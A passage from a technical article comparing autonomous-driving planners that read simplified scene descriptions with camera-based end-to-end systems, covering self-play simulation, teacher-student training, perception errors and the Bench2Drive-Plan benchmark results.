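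The data came from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate model estimated how likely each segment was to end in a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove it again. On the hardest segments, the combined method failed 38% less often than imitation alone and 40% less often than reinforcement learning alone. Without imitation, the policy swerved and changed speed abruptly.

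Training on only the hardest 1% of segments made plain imitation much worse, while the method that combined imitation with rewards still performed well. This fits the idea that rewards matter most where recordings are scarce. But the other road users only replayed their recorded movements, so the policy could not learn how other drivers respond when it pulls out.

### Self-play

In self-play, every road user in the simulator is a copy of the policy being trained, so the road users react to one another and improve as the policy does. Self-play needs an enormous amount of driving, so the simulation has to take little compute.

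Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple built a simulator called GigaFlow for *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). It runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. The policy takes lists of nearby vehicles, lane points, road edges, stop lines and traffic lights as input. This input is similar in kind to ChauffeurNet's, but the policy outputs control actions instead of a trajectory.

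Each simulated driver is rewarded for reaching a series of goals and penalized for collisions, running red lights and harsh movements. The simulator varies the weights of these rewards between drivers, so some drive cautiously and a few even drive against the traffic. A driver knows only its own weights, so it has to cope with neighbours it can't predict. Since most driving is uneventful, training discards up to 80% of the steps and keeps those in which an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

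GigaFlow runs about 360,000 times faster than real time and costs less than $5 per million kilometres. The full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days for less than $8,000.

The policy used no human driving data, yet it beat the best specialised planners on three benchmarks: CARLA, nuPlan, and Waymax, which replays Waymo's recordings. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each one and blamed none on the policy. Nine were caused by invalid starting positions or sensor noise, four involved simulated pedestrians who walked into the car, and in two another vehicle ran a red light.

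In another test, the simulated cars averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police, but the two figures aren't comparable because every simulated car was a copy of the same policy, set to put safety first, and none depended on a real perception system. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that they can't make claims about the physical world until someone transfers such a policy to it.

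*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce GigaFlow using public software, with the eventual aim of driving in Tartu, Estonia. The policies did not reach GigaFlow's performance.

A more basic problem is that copies of one policy can learn conventions that people don't follow. If they all learn that the car on the wider road yields, they will rarely crash into each other, but they may crash into human drivers. *SPACeR* (2025) addresses this by rewarding the policy for behaving like a separate model trained on human driving.

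*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tests adding a small amount of human driving data to self-play training. With 100 training maps and no human data, the policy caused collisions in 28.9% of tests among simple rule-following vehicles. Adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to 16.8%, though adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8%. Using 1,000 maps and no human data reduced it to 5.8%, so more varied maps helped more than human examples.

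### Teachers that see the true state

An end-to-end system can also benefit from this cheap simulation, if a privileged policy acts as its teacher. Guan and colleagues' survey credits the method to *Learning by Cheating*, a 2019 system in which a teacher with access to the true state trained a student that saw only images. A recent version works like this:

1. A small teacher policy learns by reinforcement in a simulator that holds only boxes, lanes and other such data.
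2. The student, which reads camera images, drives in a second simulator that generates those images.
3. At each situation the student reaches, the software copies the positions of all road users into the first simulator. The teacher drives on from there for a few seconds.
4. The student trains to plan the path that the teacher took, then drives again.

This is DAgger with a learned expert instead of a human one. The teacher does all the trial and error in simulation, where each of the millions of attempts it needs takes very little compute.

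In *OPTED*, Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) used this method to improve two existing camera-based systems: a version of TransFuser, and VaVAM, which builds on a video model. They trained these student systems on 1,669 photorealistic reconstructions of real drives, each 20 seconds long, and tested them on 441 others. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays from a corridor around the recorded path, and otherwise the score depends on the car's progress.

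| Extra training | TransFuser score (%) | VaVAM score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 3.9 |
| Copying the recorded drivers | 12.8 | 25.2 |
| Corrections that lead back to the recorded path | 32.9 | 30.7 |
| OPTED | 41.8 | 37.1 |

More imitation of human drivers brought TransFuser's plans much closer to the drivers' paths but halved its score. OPTED gave the best result for both TransFuser and VaVAM, but neither drove well. TransFuser still caused a collision or left the road about once every 430 metres, and VaVAM about once every 250. The teacher scored 64.8% in the same scenes. Part of VaVAM's poor performance came from its controller. Limiting combined braking and cornering forces to what the tyres could deliver raised its score from 37.1% to 50.6%, with no change to the network.

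Direct reinforcement learning from realistic images would have taken too long, so Da Col and colleagues measured the saving in a separate experiment where the student, like the teacher, took boxes and lanes as input. The student reached 95% of the teacher's score after 6,800 drives, compared with 6.2 million for direct reinforcement learning.

In their tests with realistic images, eight H100 processors took 524 seconds to run 32 drives of 20 seconds with VaVAM. At that speed, 6,800 of the nine-second drives in the separate experiment would take about 14 hours, and 6.2 million would take about a year and five months. The teacher's labelling took only 13.5 seconds per round.

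The teachers that drove best were harder for students to imitate. Two teachers with a memory of earlier moments scored about 97%, against 93% for the one the team chose. But their students drove only 66% and 56% as far between infractions as the teachers did, while the chosen teacher's student drove 90% as far. A student that sees only the present can't reproduce decisions that depend on memory.

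OPTED weakens the simulation argument for mid-to-mid policies. A company can do its reinforcement learning on boxes and lanes and still equip the car with a camera-based system that may not need that mid-level representation on the road.

### When the teacher sees too much

The student's cameras may also miss what the teacher was reacting to. For example, the teacher receives everyone's position, so it may brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. The student's cameras show only the van on an empty street, so the student is trained to brake for no visible reason.

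Nguyen and colleagues divide the problem into three parts, which they studied in the CARLA simulator with a teacher made of hand-written rules:

- **Visibility.** The teacher reacted to road users that the student could not see. They removed those outside the student's camera view, taking account of weather and time of day, and ignored traffic lights outside it too.
- **Uncertainty.** The teacher had exact speeds and accelerations and could safely leave small gaps, which are dangerous for a student that has to estimate them. They made the teacher slow down at night and in heavy rain, brake for visible hazards nearby, and treat oncoming cars as larger than they were when turning.
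- **Intent.** The teacher had the full route, while the student had a single target point.

Changing what the teacher reacted to raised the student's driving score on long routes from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100, with the same network and the same amount of data. The teacher's own score did not change. On a benchmark of short routes, where the student already scored much higher, the gain was only 1.4 points. Changing how the student processes its target point brought the long-route score to 40.7, and giving it three target points instead of one brought it to 42.1.

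A mid-to-mid planner has the same problem if it learns in a simulator that lists every road user, because the perception system in a real car won't report the hidden ones. ChauffeurNet avoided most of this problem by training on recorded perception output.

### Generated sensor data

The case for simulating only boxes and lanes was stronger when realistic sensor data was hard to produce. One way to produce it is to reconstruct a recorded street in 3D, but the rendered images get worse when the simulated car drives far from the recorded route.

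In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates the scene instead. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can control it through the car's driving actions, written instructions about things like weather, and the layout of roads, lights and other road users. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant on the road. Waymo did not publish a measure of how closely a car's behaviour in these scenes matches its behaviour on real streets.

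A simpler approach is to draw the boxes from where the car's cameras would be. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that does this for every road user at every step. Vehicles are plain coloured blocks, traffic lights are discs, and there are no textures or shadows. Drawing takes about 10% of the training time. The paper's policy, Alberti, learned entirely by self-play over about 35 million kilometres, using four such views of 96 by 54 pixels each.

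On the training maps, with medium traffic, Alberti drove 11.6 kilometres between infractions, while a policy that received exact lists of boxes and lanes drove 33.5. Much of the difference came from Alberti running red lights, probably because a distant light covers only a few pixels. Alberti did better on road layouts from Waymo's recordings, again drawn as blocks. It reached 86% of its goals, compared with 72% for the other policy, and had fewer than half as many collisions.

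Yin and colleagues also tested both policies at blind corners where a building or another obstacle hid an oncoming car. Alberti approached more slowly than the policy with the exact lists, and it was just as cautious at similar corners with no hidden car. The other policy accelerated at those empty corners. Its lists showed that the road was clear, which a real car could not have detected.

### How much of the cost advantage remains

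The published speeds allow a rough comparison. A step here means one update of one simulated car.

| Simulator | What the policy receives | Steps per second per processor | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaFlow | Lists of boxes, lane points and lights | 153,000 | A100 |
| Pictura | Four small drawn camera views | 41,000 | H100 |
| AlpaSim, as used for OPTED | Photorealistic views of reconstructed streets | 1.5 | H100 |

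The first two speeds include training the network, and the third covers only driving. The table understates GigaFlow's advantage over Pictura, because Pictura ran on the H100, a newer and faster processor, and because each GigaFlow step covers more than twice the distance. By these figures, Pictura's simple camera views make simulation about four times slower than GigaFlow's, and photorealistic views make it about 100,000 times slower.

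Some of that larger gap comes from the policy, because VaVAM has at least ten times as many parameters as GigaFlow's policy. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) compared rendering speed alone in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*. Their simulator, which also draws plain blocks from the car's viewpoint, was about 1,000 times faster than one that renders realistic reconstructions at the same resolution.

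Most of the computation therefore goes into realism, and the choice between an overhead description and a camera view matters much less. But Pictura's views show only what is in the underlying list of boxes and lanes. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that such a simulator can't represent debris, unusual obstacles, weather or lighting.

A policy trained on coloured blocks also has to learn to process real photographs. Rowe and colleagues froze their network's planner and retrained only its image processor, using real photographs paired with drawings of the same scenes. Müller and colleagues similarly swapped labelling networks, but in Rowe's system the planner's input is a learned embedding. The adapted system scored 33.2 on a photorealistic driving test, against 20.7 for the same network trained to copy human drivers. Without the step that matched the embeddings of photographs to those of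 drawings, the score fell to 18.5.

Waymo keeps a compact description of the scene even though it can generate sensor data. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives three reasons why its main model outputs objects and road layout as well as learned embeddings, and one is efficient closed-loop simulation at very large scale. Waymo uses this simulation for reinforcement learning as well as testing, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts the simulated distance in the tens of billions of miles. Waymo also built a more efficient variant of the World Model to run longer scenes, but did not say how much more efficient it is. Waymo generated the sensor data in its December 2025 examples starting from the compact description, which specified the positions of the road users and the colours of the lights.

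## What does a planner lose when it sees only boxes and lanes?

A compact scene description is easy to simulate because it leaves out most of the street. People decide in advance which facts it includes, and the planner can't respond to anything else. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *EMMA*, a Waymo paper on a driving model built on Google's Gemini. They write that interfaces designed by experts "may struggle to adapt to novel environments" because people define them with particular scenarios in mind, and their examples include ChauffeurNet, an earlier Waymo system. They offer this as a reason for their own design, not as a measured result.

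### Hand signals, glances and fires

Suppose a police officer directing traffic at a junction holds up a hand to stop a car that has a green light. ChauffeurNet's input image shows the officer as a small rectangle, like any other pedestrian, and the lane in the dark grey of a green light. The network may slow down for a person in the road, but nothing in its input represents the order to stop. The input also wouldn't show the officer waving the car through a red light.

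Engineers could patch this case with separate software that recognises the gesture and shades the lane as if its light were red or green. But the shading could not represent an instruction to drive around a lorry on the wrong side of the road.

A pedestrian's gaze is harder to add to the drawing. In one example from Hwang and colleagues, their model describes a pedestrian on the pavement who is "looking toward the road" and may be about to cross. In ChauffeurNet's drawing, a person half a metre across fills two or three pixels each way. The person is drawn as a rectangle, which looks the same after half a turn, so someone facing the road looks the same as someone with their back to it. The difference shows only once the pedestrian starts walking, at between one and two pixels per frame. If the movement takes half a second to become clear, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 7 metres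 in that time.

Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire on the road ahead, with clear lanes beside it. A planner given only boxes and lanes can't distinguish this vehicle from an ordinary parked car, which ChauffeurNet learned to drive around. Waymo uses a vision-language model, which interprets images using general knowledge, to signal that the car should take another route or turn around.

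Engineers could add fields to the planner's input for fire, floodwater and fallen cables, but only after thinking of each hazard. Some situations don't fit in one field. Hwang and colleagues point out that recognising a temporary road closure takes several cues from the scene.

Camera input alone doesn't solve the problem, because a planner that receives the pixels of the flames probably won't have learned to turn around if its training data contains no burning vehicles. The direct way to measure what a planner loses without camera images is to give a privileged planner those images as well and see whether it drives better.

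### One wrong box

Perception systems usually attach a confidence score to each detection, and only detections above a threshold become boxes. ChauffeurNet's drawing omits that score, so a car that barely passes the threshold looks the same as one the system has tracked for ten seconds. An unreadable traffic light also looks the same as a green one.

If the perception system misses the car parked 22 metres ahead for one frame, the newest of the five pictures lacks its rectangle while the older ones still show it. Bansal and colleagues did not test whether the network would still drive as if the car were there. If the system misses the car for a full second, none of the five pictures shows it. At 30 kilometres per hour, the self-driving car covers 8 metres in that second and can still stop when the box appears. At 50, it covers 14 metres and has about 8 left, but hard braking at 8 metres per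 second squared needs 12 metres.

A misplaced box can be just as dangerous. Suppose the network has learned to pass parked cars with a gap of 60 centimetres. If the box is half a metre too far to the right, the actual gap is 10 centimetres. A box that jumps sideways by one pixel between frames appears to move at 1 metre per second, so a parked car can look as if it is pulling out.

*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) measures how often detector quality matters to a planner. It tested PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that reads boxes, at 1,440 moments from recorded drives, once with the tracks a low-compute detector would report and once with those of a full detector. The planner's safety loss differed at 45 moments, or about 3%, and at only 6 when the test left out boxes that matched no road user in the recording. These phantom boxes therefore changed the plans' safety far more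 often than missed road users did. The test restarted the planner at every moment, so errors could not build up as they would on the road. A car that replans five times a second also makes 1,440 plans in less than five minutes, so even rare differences could come up often.

A planner can allow for uncertainty if it receives it. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, describe a planner that represents the forecast position of each vehicle by a mean μ and a covariance Σ, which records how uncertain the position is in each direction. Around each mean it draws the ellipse

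(y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ) ≤ β

and enlarges it by the size of the two vehicles. The planner must keep its own car out of the enlarged region. β sets the probability that the ellipse contains the other vehicle's centre. For 95%, β is 5.99, and if the uncertainty is equal in all directions, the ellipse is a circle with a radius of 2.45 standard deviations. A standard deviation of 0.2 metres adds about half a metre of room, and one of 0.5 metres adds 1.2.

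One study compared two models that supplied forecasts to this planner. The first receives only the road users' movements, and the second can also take class probabilities, such as 70% cyclist and 30% pedestrian. In closed-loop nuPlan tests that planned eight seconds ahead, the planner scored 0.55 with the first model and 0.79 with the second. A baseline that assumed constant speeds scored 0.72. But nuPlan contains no class probabilities, so the second model had none to use. The result supports forecasts with a realistic spread but is weak evidence for passing on class uncertainty.

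The rendered image could include some of this information. For instance, a renderer could draw uncertain detections as fainter boxes without changing the rest of the design.

### When the perception system changes

A planner trained on one perception system's output also learns that system's systematic errors. If the system draws every vehicle 20 centimetres too wide on each side, drivers who left 80 centimetres beside a parked car appear to have left 60, and the network learns to leave 60. If an update then corrects the boxes, the planner will pass 60 centimetres from the real car, so the improvement in perception makes the driving worse.

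Moving to a different vehicle can degrade perception much more. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested published camera-based detectors on new vehicles. On a vehicle with five cameras, a detector trained on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, had a mean average precision for vehicles of 0.041, on a scale from 0 to 1, even with the correct camera calibration. A planner that relied on its boxes would have had almost no usable information about other vehicles.

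Zhu and colleagues traced the errors to assumptions that the detectors had learned from the original vehicle. One is camera height, because the same point on the road appears further below the horizon from a higher camera. If a detector trained with cameras 1.5 metres up estimates distance only from this cue, cameras at 1.75 metres make a car 22 metres away seem 19 metres away. Another is the time between frames, since a second detector updates its speed estimates by dividing a change in position by that time. It was trained with half a second between updates, but the new vehicles recorded ten frames a second. At that rate, a position error of 10 centimetres adds 1 metre per second to the speed estimate instead of 0.2, and parked vehicles appear to move. Correcting the images, the height and the timing raised the first detector's score from 0.041 to 0.420 without retraining.

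When the interface is a learned embedding, a much smaller change can break the planner. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) took an end-to-end system whose policy reads a compact embedding, kept that policy fixed and replaced the perception network. They prepared seven such updates and tested driving after three of them. The test route in the CARLA simulator was about 300 metres long and included a right turn into dense traffic at a junction without lights.

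They also tried "stitching", which converts the new embedding z₂ into the old one z₁. The simpler version fits a matrix A and an offset b so that z₁ ≈ Az₂ + b, using 2,048 pairs of embeddings. The other trains one small convolutional layer on labelled scenes. The table gives driving scores out of 100.

| Change to the perception network | Policy unchanged | Policy retrained | Linear stitching | Convolutional stitching |
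|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | – | – | – |
| New random starting weights | 34.9 | 99.1 | 96.0 | 98.5 |
| Different sensor layout | 15.3 | 97.6 | 43.8 | 91.2 |
| Training on real streets instead of simulated ones | 34.8 | 35.1 | 35.6 | 89.9 |

After the change of sensors, retraining took 22 hours and convolutional stitching took less than one. The comparison in the last row unfairly favours stitching because the new network barely recognised simulated streets. The stitching layer learned from labelled simulated scenes, while the retrained policy had to use the network's poor embedding unchanged. All the scores come from a single traffic scenario.

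In Li and colleagues' results, new random starting weights alone cut the score from 98.6 to 34.9. Two networks that recognise a scene equally well can encode it differently, but a box's position in metres means the same thing whichever network produces it. The accuracy of the boxes can still change, but these results support a readable interface more than they count against one.

### Embeddings beside the boxes, and joint training

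The fix closest to the original design keeps the boxes and lanes and gives the planner learned embeddings as well, as Waymo's current model does. An embedding can carry information about smoke, a raised hand or uncertainty in a box without anyone defining a field for it. The boxes can still be used for simulation and checking, but they no longer contain everything that affects the plan, so a simulator that produces only boxes can't supply the planner's full input. The embedding may also need fixing after each perception update.

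Joint training, as in UniAD, gives up more. It minimises a sum of the form

L = L_plan + Σᵢ λᵢLᵢ

where L_plan measures the error in the path, each Lᵢ the error in one readable output, such as the boxes or the map, and λᵢ its weight. In a mid-to-mid system, perception learns from the Lᵢ alone. A box half a metre out of place then costs the same whether the car is beside the planned path or in a side street. Including L_plan makes the error beside the path more costly, because it spoils the plan. The planner can also adapt to the errors that perception still makes.

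The drawback is that the modules learn to fit one another, so engineers can't replace the tracker and assume that the planner will work as before.

### Perception only during training

Another approach uses perception models only during training. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues, 2026) tests two versions on six camera-based driving models. In the first, an image-labelling network separates the roads, vehicles, people, signs and lights in each training image from background such as sky, plants and buildings, and the driving model learns to suppress background features. In the second, a small network summarises the detected boxes, the route and the driver's path, and the driving model learns to give similar embeddings to scenes with similar summaries.

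They scored the models on NavHard, a difficult part of the NAVSIM benchmark that also tests recovery from shifted starting positions.

- Suppressing the background raised the average score of all six models, by 0.3 to 1.0 points. For DrivoR, their main model, it rose from 46.3 to 46.7.
- Guidance from boxes raised DrivoR's score to 47.7 and that of another model, Drive-JEPA, from 32.2 to 33.5. It lowered the scores of the other four by 0.1 to 0.9 points.
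- Using both raised DrivoR's score by 1.1 points, less than guidance from boxes alone.

Scores vary by about one point between runs of the same recipe, and each average covers only three to five runs. If suppressing the background had no effect, all six averages would still rise by chance about one time in 64. The benefit is probably real but small.

In another of their tests, fading out the sky, plants and buildings in the image before DrivoR processed it cut the score from 46.3 to 42.9, although no one would put those things in a scene description. In a different test, adding the road layout to the summary of boxes and route removed the gain from guidance. People had misjudged what matters for driving, both in what they would include and in what they would leave out, as Bojarski and colleagues had warned in 2016.

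### No perception modules at all

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ReDrive*, drop the perception tasks even from training. Their system learns in three stages:

1. A network that has already learned from general video trains further on driving video by predicting hidden parts of it.
2. The network trains together with a planner and a predictor. The predictor receives the path that the driver took and predicts the embedding of the next four frames.
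3. The team freezes the video network and the predictor, and the planner trains on its own paths.

The second stage of training minimises L_plan + λL_feat, where L_feat is the error in the predicted embedding. UniAD also adds other losses to its planning loss, but here the extra target comes from the video and needs no labelled boxes. The predictor is used only in training, not when the car drives.

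ReDrive scored 91.0 on the first version of NAVSIM, compared with 83.4 for UniAD and 94.8 for human drivers. It scored 90.8 on the second version and 34.4 on NavHard.

ReDrive's strength comes mostly from what its network learned from video before it learned to plan, so leaving out perception modules does not explain its lead over UniAD. When DINOv2, an image network, replaced the video network and later training stayed the same, the system scored 84.4 on the first version of NAVSIM. The video networks scored 89.9 to 90.8, depending on clip length. Predicting the future added only 0.7 points.

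Its NavHard score is also well below the 48.3 that Zhang and colleagues measured for the published four-camera version of DrivoR. DrivoR also drives without perception modules, but it proposes several paths and ranks them by the benchmark's own criteria.

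## How do the two kinds of policy compare on the same test?

For years, the published scores of privileged planners and sensor-based systems could not be compared, because researchers trained the two kinds of policy on different data, tested them in different simulators and penalised different mistakes. Researchers mostly test privileged planners on nuPlan's recorded boxes and lanes, and sensor-based systems on NAVSIM or Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator.

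In November 2026, *Bench2Drive-Plan* put five privileged planners through Bench2Drive under the same rules as the sensor-based systems.

### Seventeen systems on 220 routes

The five planners learned from Bench2Drive's standard training set, 950 short recordings from 12 simulated towns. They then drove 220 other routes of about 150 metres each. Five routes cover each of 44 kinds of situation, such as a parked obstacle on a two-way street, a construction site, or an emergency vehicle approaching from behind.

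The main measure is the Driving Score:

DS = (1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ · Πⱼ pᵢⱼ

N is the number of routes, Rᵢ the percentage of route i that the car completed, and pᵢⱼ a factor below 1 for each infraction on that route. Each collision with another vehicle multiplies the route's score by 0.6, so a car that finishes a route with one collision scores 60, and with two it scores 36. A second measure, the success rate, is the share of routes that the car finishes without any infraction except driving too slowly.

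The privileged planners differ in how they receive the true scene and how they plan. PLUTO takes lists of numbers, proposes many paths along the nearby lanes and picks the one it scores highest. Diffusion Planner takes similar lists and refines random noise into a path. InstructDriver is a language model that takes the scene as text and writes coordinates. BEV-RGB and BEV-Mask take overhead drawings as input.

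The benchmark compares them with twelve sensor-based systems. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *HiP-AD* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describe the two best.

| System | Input | Driving Score | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | Several cameras | 86.77 | 69 |
| SimLingo | One camera | 85.07 | 67 |
| PLUTO | True scene, as lists | 64.74 | 36 |
| Drive-JEPA | Front camera | 64.52 | 37 |
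| DriveDPO | Cameras and lidar | 62.02 | 31 |
| DriveTransformer | Several cameras | 60.20 | 36 |
| Diffusion Planner | True scene, as lists | 58.78 | 26 |
| InstructDriver | True scene, as text | 57.16 | 24 |
| BEV-RGB | True scene, as one colour drawing | 51.10 | 21 |
| BEV-Mask | True scene, as 38 black-and-white layers | 41.30 | 14 |
| UniAD | Several cameras | 38.69 | 19 |
| VAD | Several cameras | 38.65 | 17 |

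The other five sensor-based systems scored between 50 and 62. PLUTO therefore beat ten of the twelve, some of them narrowly, and lost to the best two by more than 20 points.

Small differences in this table mean little, because published scores for the same system vary. Tang and colleagues list UniAD at 45.81 and ThinkTwice at 62.44, while *Bench2Drive-Plan* lists them at 38.69 and 52.84. The scores for SimLingo and HiP-AD match those in their own 2025 papers. If the test became harder in between, these two leaders may have an unfair advantage, but their lead over PLUTO is about twice the 9.6-point gap between ThinkTwice's two scores.

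### The planners closest to ChauffeurNet

Like ChauffeurNet, BEV-RGB and BEV-Mask take a top-down drawing of the scene as input, at the same 0.2 metres per pixel. Their drawing covers a smaller area, a 60-metre square.

The two planners had almost the same network and training, yet BEV-RGB scored ten points higher. *Bench2Drive-Plan* attributes this to the way the scene is encoded. Part of the reason may be that both networks had first learned to classify ordinary photographs, which have three colour channels. BEV-RGB could keep the first layer of that network, while the team had to widen BEV-Mask's first layer to take 38 channels.

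Neither score is a good estimate of how ChauffeurNet would do. Both planners learned only by copying the expert, without perturbed trajectories, environment losses or imitation dropout, so they are most like M0, the weakest version of ChauffeurNet. They also output a single path and were trained to minimise its squared distance from the expert's. This favours averages of the plausible paths, which ChauffeurNet's heatmap was designed to avoid.

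PLUTO's training is closer to ChauffeurNet's, since its original recipe includes perturbed examples and a collision penalty, but PLUTO doesn't take a drawing as input. No planner in the comparison combines the drawn input with ChauffeurNet's full training. On the five routes with a parked obstacle on a two-way street, PLUTO averaged 76, BEV-RGB 50 and BEV-Mask 37.

Choices about the scene description can matter as much as the choice of planner. Diffusion Planner describes each lane by 20 points, whatever its length, so on a 200-metre lane the points are more than 10 metres apart. In nuPlan, 5% of lanes are longer than 100 metres, compared with 22% in Bench2Drive. Cutting each lane to the stretch near the car before placing the points raised the planner's score from 37.80 to 58.78.

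### Why SimLingo and HiP-AD lead

SimLingo trained on different data than the other systems did. Renz and colleagues collected 3.1 million samples, or about 215 hours, by letting a hand-written program called PDM-Lite drive in CARLA. To see how much this mattered, they retrained an older camera system, TCP, on a similar mix of data. Its score fell from 49.30 to 45.65. PDM-Lite drives at different speeds from the expert that generated the standard data, and when the team also adjusted the controller to match, the score rose to 63.45. Together, the new data and the adjusted controller raised TCP's score by about 14 points, and SimLingo still scored 22 points higher.

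HiP-AD used the standard 950 recordings, so extra data can't explain its lead. Tang and colleagues attribute the lead to the form of its plans and the way it looks up image details near the planned path. On a quarter of the test routes, a version with neither feature scored 41.3. Adding only the image lookup raised the score to 49.7, adding only the new form of plan raised it to 76.4, and adding both raised it to 88.3.

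Both leading systems plan the car's path and speed separately. SimLingo plans one set of points a metre apart, which the steering follows, and another set a quarter of a second apart, which sets the speed. When a car stands still, points spaced only by time all fall on the same spot and no longer show which way to go. HiP-AD plans several versions of both sets. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the car ran out of time on 42% of routes with timed points alone and on 2% with the complete design.

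Like ChauffeurNet, the five privileged planners output only timed positions, which they pass to Bench2Drive's standard controller. This controller cuts the throttle whenever the car exceeds 5 metres per second (18 km/h). The gap of more than 20 points between PLUTO and the two leaders therefore reflects differences in plan formats and controllers as well as inputs. *Bench2Drive-Plan* does not test PLUTO with the leaders' formats.

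The table also omits PDM-Lite, the strongest evidence for privileged planning. PDM-Lite reads the true state of the scene, and SimLingo learned to drive by imitating it. Since SimLingo scores 85, PDM-Lite probably drives at least as well, so a planner with access to the true scene can probably score higher than PLUTO's 64.74.

Of the two leaders, only HiP-AD has an intermediate representation. It is trained jointly to detect road users, forecast their movements, map the lanes and plan. SimLingo outputs no boxes or lanes. By default it writes a short comment on what the car should do and why before it plans, but a simpler version that writes nothing scored 85.94. On this benchmark, the best systems with and without a readable scene description are less than two points apart.

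A score of 85 on 150-metre routes is also far from safe driving. CARLA's official leaderboard uses much longer secret routes, where the penalties multiply over many situations. The simpler version of SimLingo scored 6.87 out of 100 there and still beat every other documented entry, including systems with lidar and a map.

### Swapping the inputs

PLUTO's results in particular situations suggest that being given the true scene doesn't ensure good decisions. PLUTO succeeded on 28% of the routes that required emergency braking, while UniAD, which had a far lower overall score, succeeded on 40%. PLUTO did much better at overtaking, with 44% to UniAD's 12%.

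*Bench2Drive-Plan* exchanged the inputs of PLUTO and VAD to isolate the effect of the input. VAD, a camera-based system from 2023, treats the scene as a set of separate objects and lanes, as PLUTO does. One hybrid kept PLUTO's planner but received VAD's learned embeddings of those objects, computed from camera images. The other kept VAD's planner but received the true scene.

| Planning part | Learned from cameras | True scene |
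|---|---|---|
| PLUTO | 61.37 | 64.74 |
| VAD | 44.31 | 48.76 |

Using the true scene raised PLUTO's score by 3.4 points and VAD's by 4.5. Changing the planning part while keeping the same kind of input changed the score by 16 or 17 points.

The team then looked for the cause of that larger difference by changing PLUTO's hybrid step by step into VAD. Removing the candidate lane lines that guide PLUTO's proposals lowered the score from 61.37 to 60.01. Adopting VAD's way of forecasting other road users lowered it to 58.39. Neither change explained much, so the team turned to smaller details of VAD's planning and training:

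- VAD predicted its path as a chain of small steps, in which an early error shifts every later position. Predicting each position directly raised the score from 44.31 to 47.48.
- VAD's planning error had too little weight in training. The network has six output branches, one for each route command, and only the branch for the current command contributes to the error, yet the original formula averages over all six.
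- VAD's planner paid attention to every possible object, including ones that the network itself considered unlikely to exist. The team removed those with a confidence below 0.5.

The second change is simple to write down. Let S be the total planning error over a batch of B examples, with K = 6 branches, T = 30 time steps and two coordinates per position. VAD used

L = S / (2 · B · K · T)

The corrected version divides by 2V, where V is the number of time steps with a recorded position to compare against. V is at most B · T, so the planning error counts at least six times as much as before. With direct positions, this change raised the score to 51.42. Filtering out doubtful objects instead raised it to 50.53, and doing both raised it to 56.38. The three changes together added 12 points, nearly three times the gain from the true scene.

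The experiment is good evidence that, in this simulator, planning design matters more than exact perception. But the effect of the input is hard to measure precisely. Each model has one score, with no repeated training runs to show how much scores vary. VAD appears twice in *Bench2Drive-Plan*, at 38.65 and, after re-evaluation, at 44.31. That gap is larger than the effect of using the true scene as input in either comparison. The camera-based PLUTO hybrid also plans three seconds ahead, while the original plans eight.

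The swap also doesn't show how a mid-to-mid policy would perform in a real car. PLUTO's camera version trained on learned embeddings, which makes it an end-to-end system with structured intermediate outputs. In a real car, a mid-to-mid policy receives finished boxes, some missing or misplaced, and none of the seventeen entries had that kind of input. CARLA's camera images are probably easier to interpret than those of real streets, which would make the performance lost to learned perception look smaller than it is.

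### Adding a camera to the true scene

If boxes and lanes leave out something important, a privileged planner should drive better when it also receives camera images. *Bench2Drive-Plan* tested this by adding the front camera view to all five planners, first in CARLA and then on NAVSIM, which uses recordings from real streets.

| Planner | Bench2Drive, without camera | With camera | NAVSIM, without camera | With camera |
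|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLUTO | 64.74 | 62.60 | 87.88 | 89.49 |
| Diffusion Planner | 58.78 | 58.05 | 87.51 | 88.36 |
| InstructDriver | 57.16 | 57.10 | 77.66 | 77.19 |
| BEV-RGB | 51.10 | 48.30 | 76.65 | 75.46 |
| BEV-Mask | 41.30 | 41.76 | 64.14 | 71.02 |

In CARLA, the images made four of the five planners slightly worse. On NAVSIM, three planners improved, but only BEV-Mask improved by a large amount, and it was the weakest planner and still trailed BEV-RGB afterwards. PLUTO gained 1.6 points.

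The CARLA result provides little evidence about how the two kinds of policy handle hand signals or burning vehicles. Bench2Drive tests 44 situations chosen in advance, and the scene description has special categories for two of the harder ones, emergency vehicles and vehicles with an open door. A planner in this test seldom needs information that the scene description has no field for.

The test also made limited use of the images. An image network compressed the whole front view into one list of numbers, and the team trained it without labels for what to look for. That list may show that the street is wet or crowded, but it might miss a police officer's raised hand, which would take up a tiny part of the picture. *Bench2Drive-Plan* acknowledges that a better way of combining the two inputs might show larger gains.

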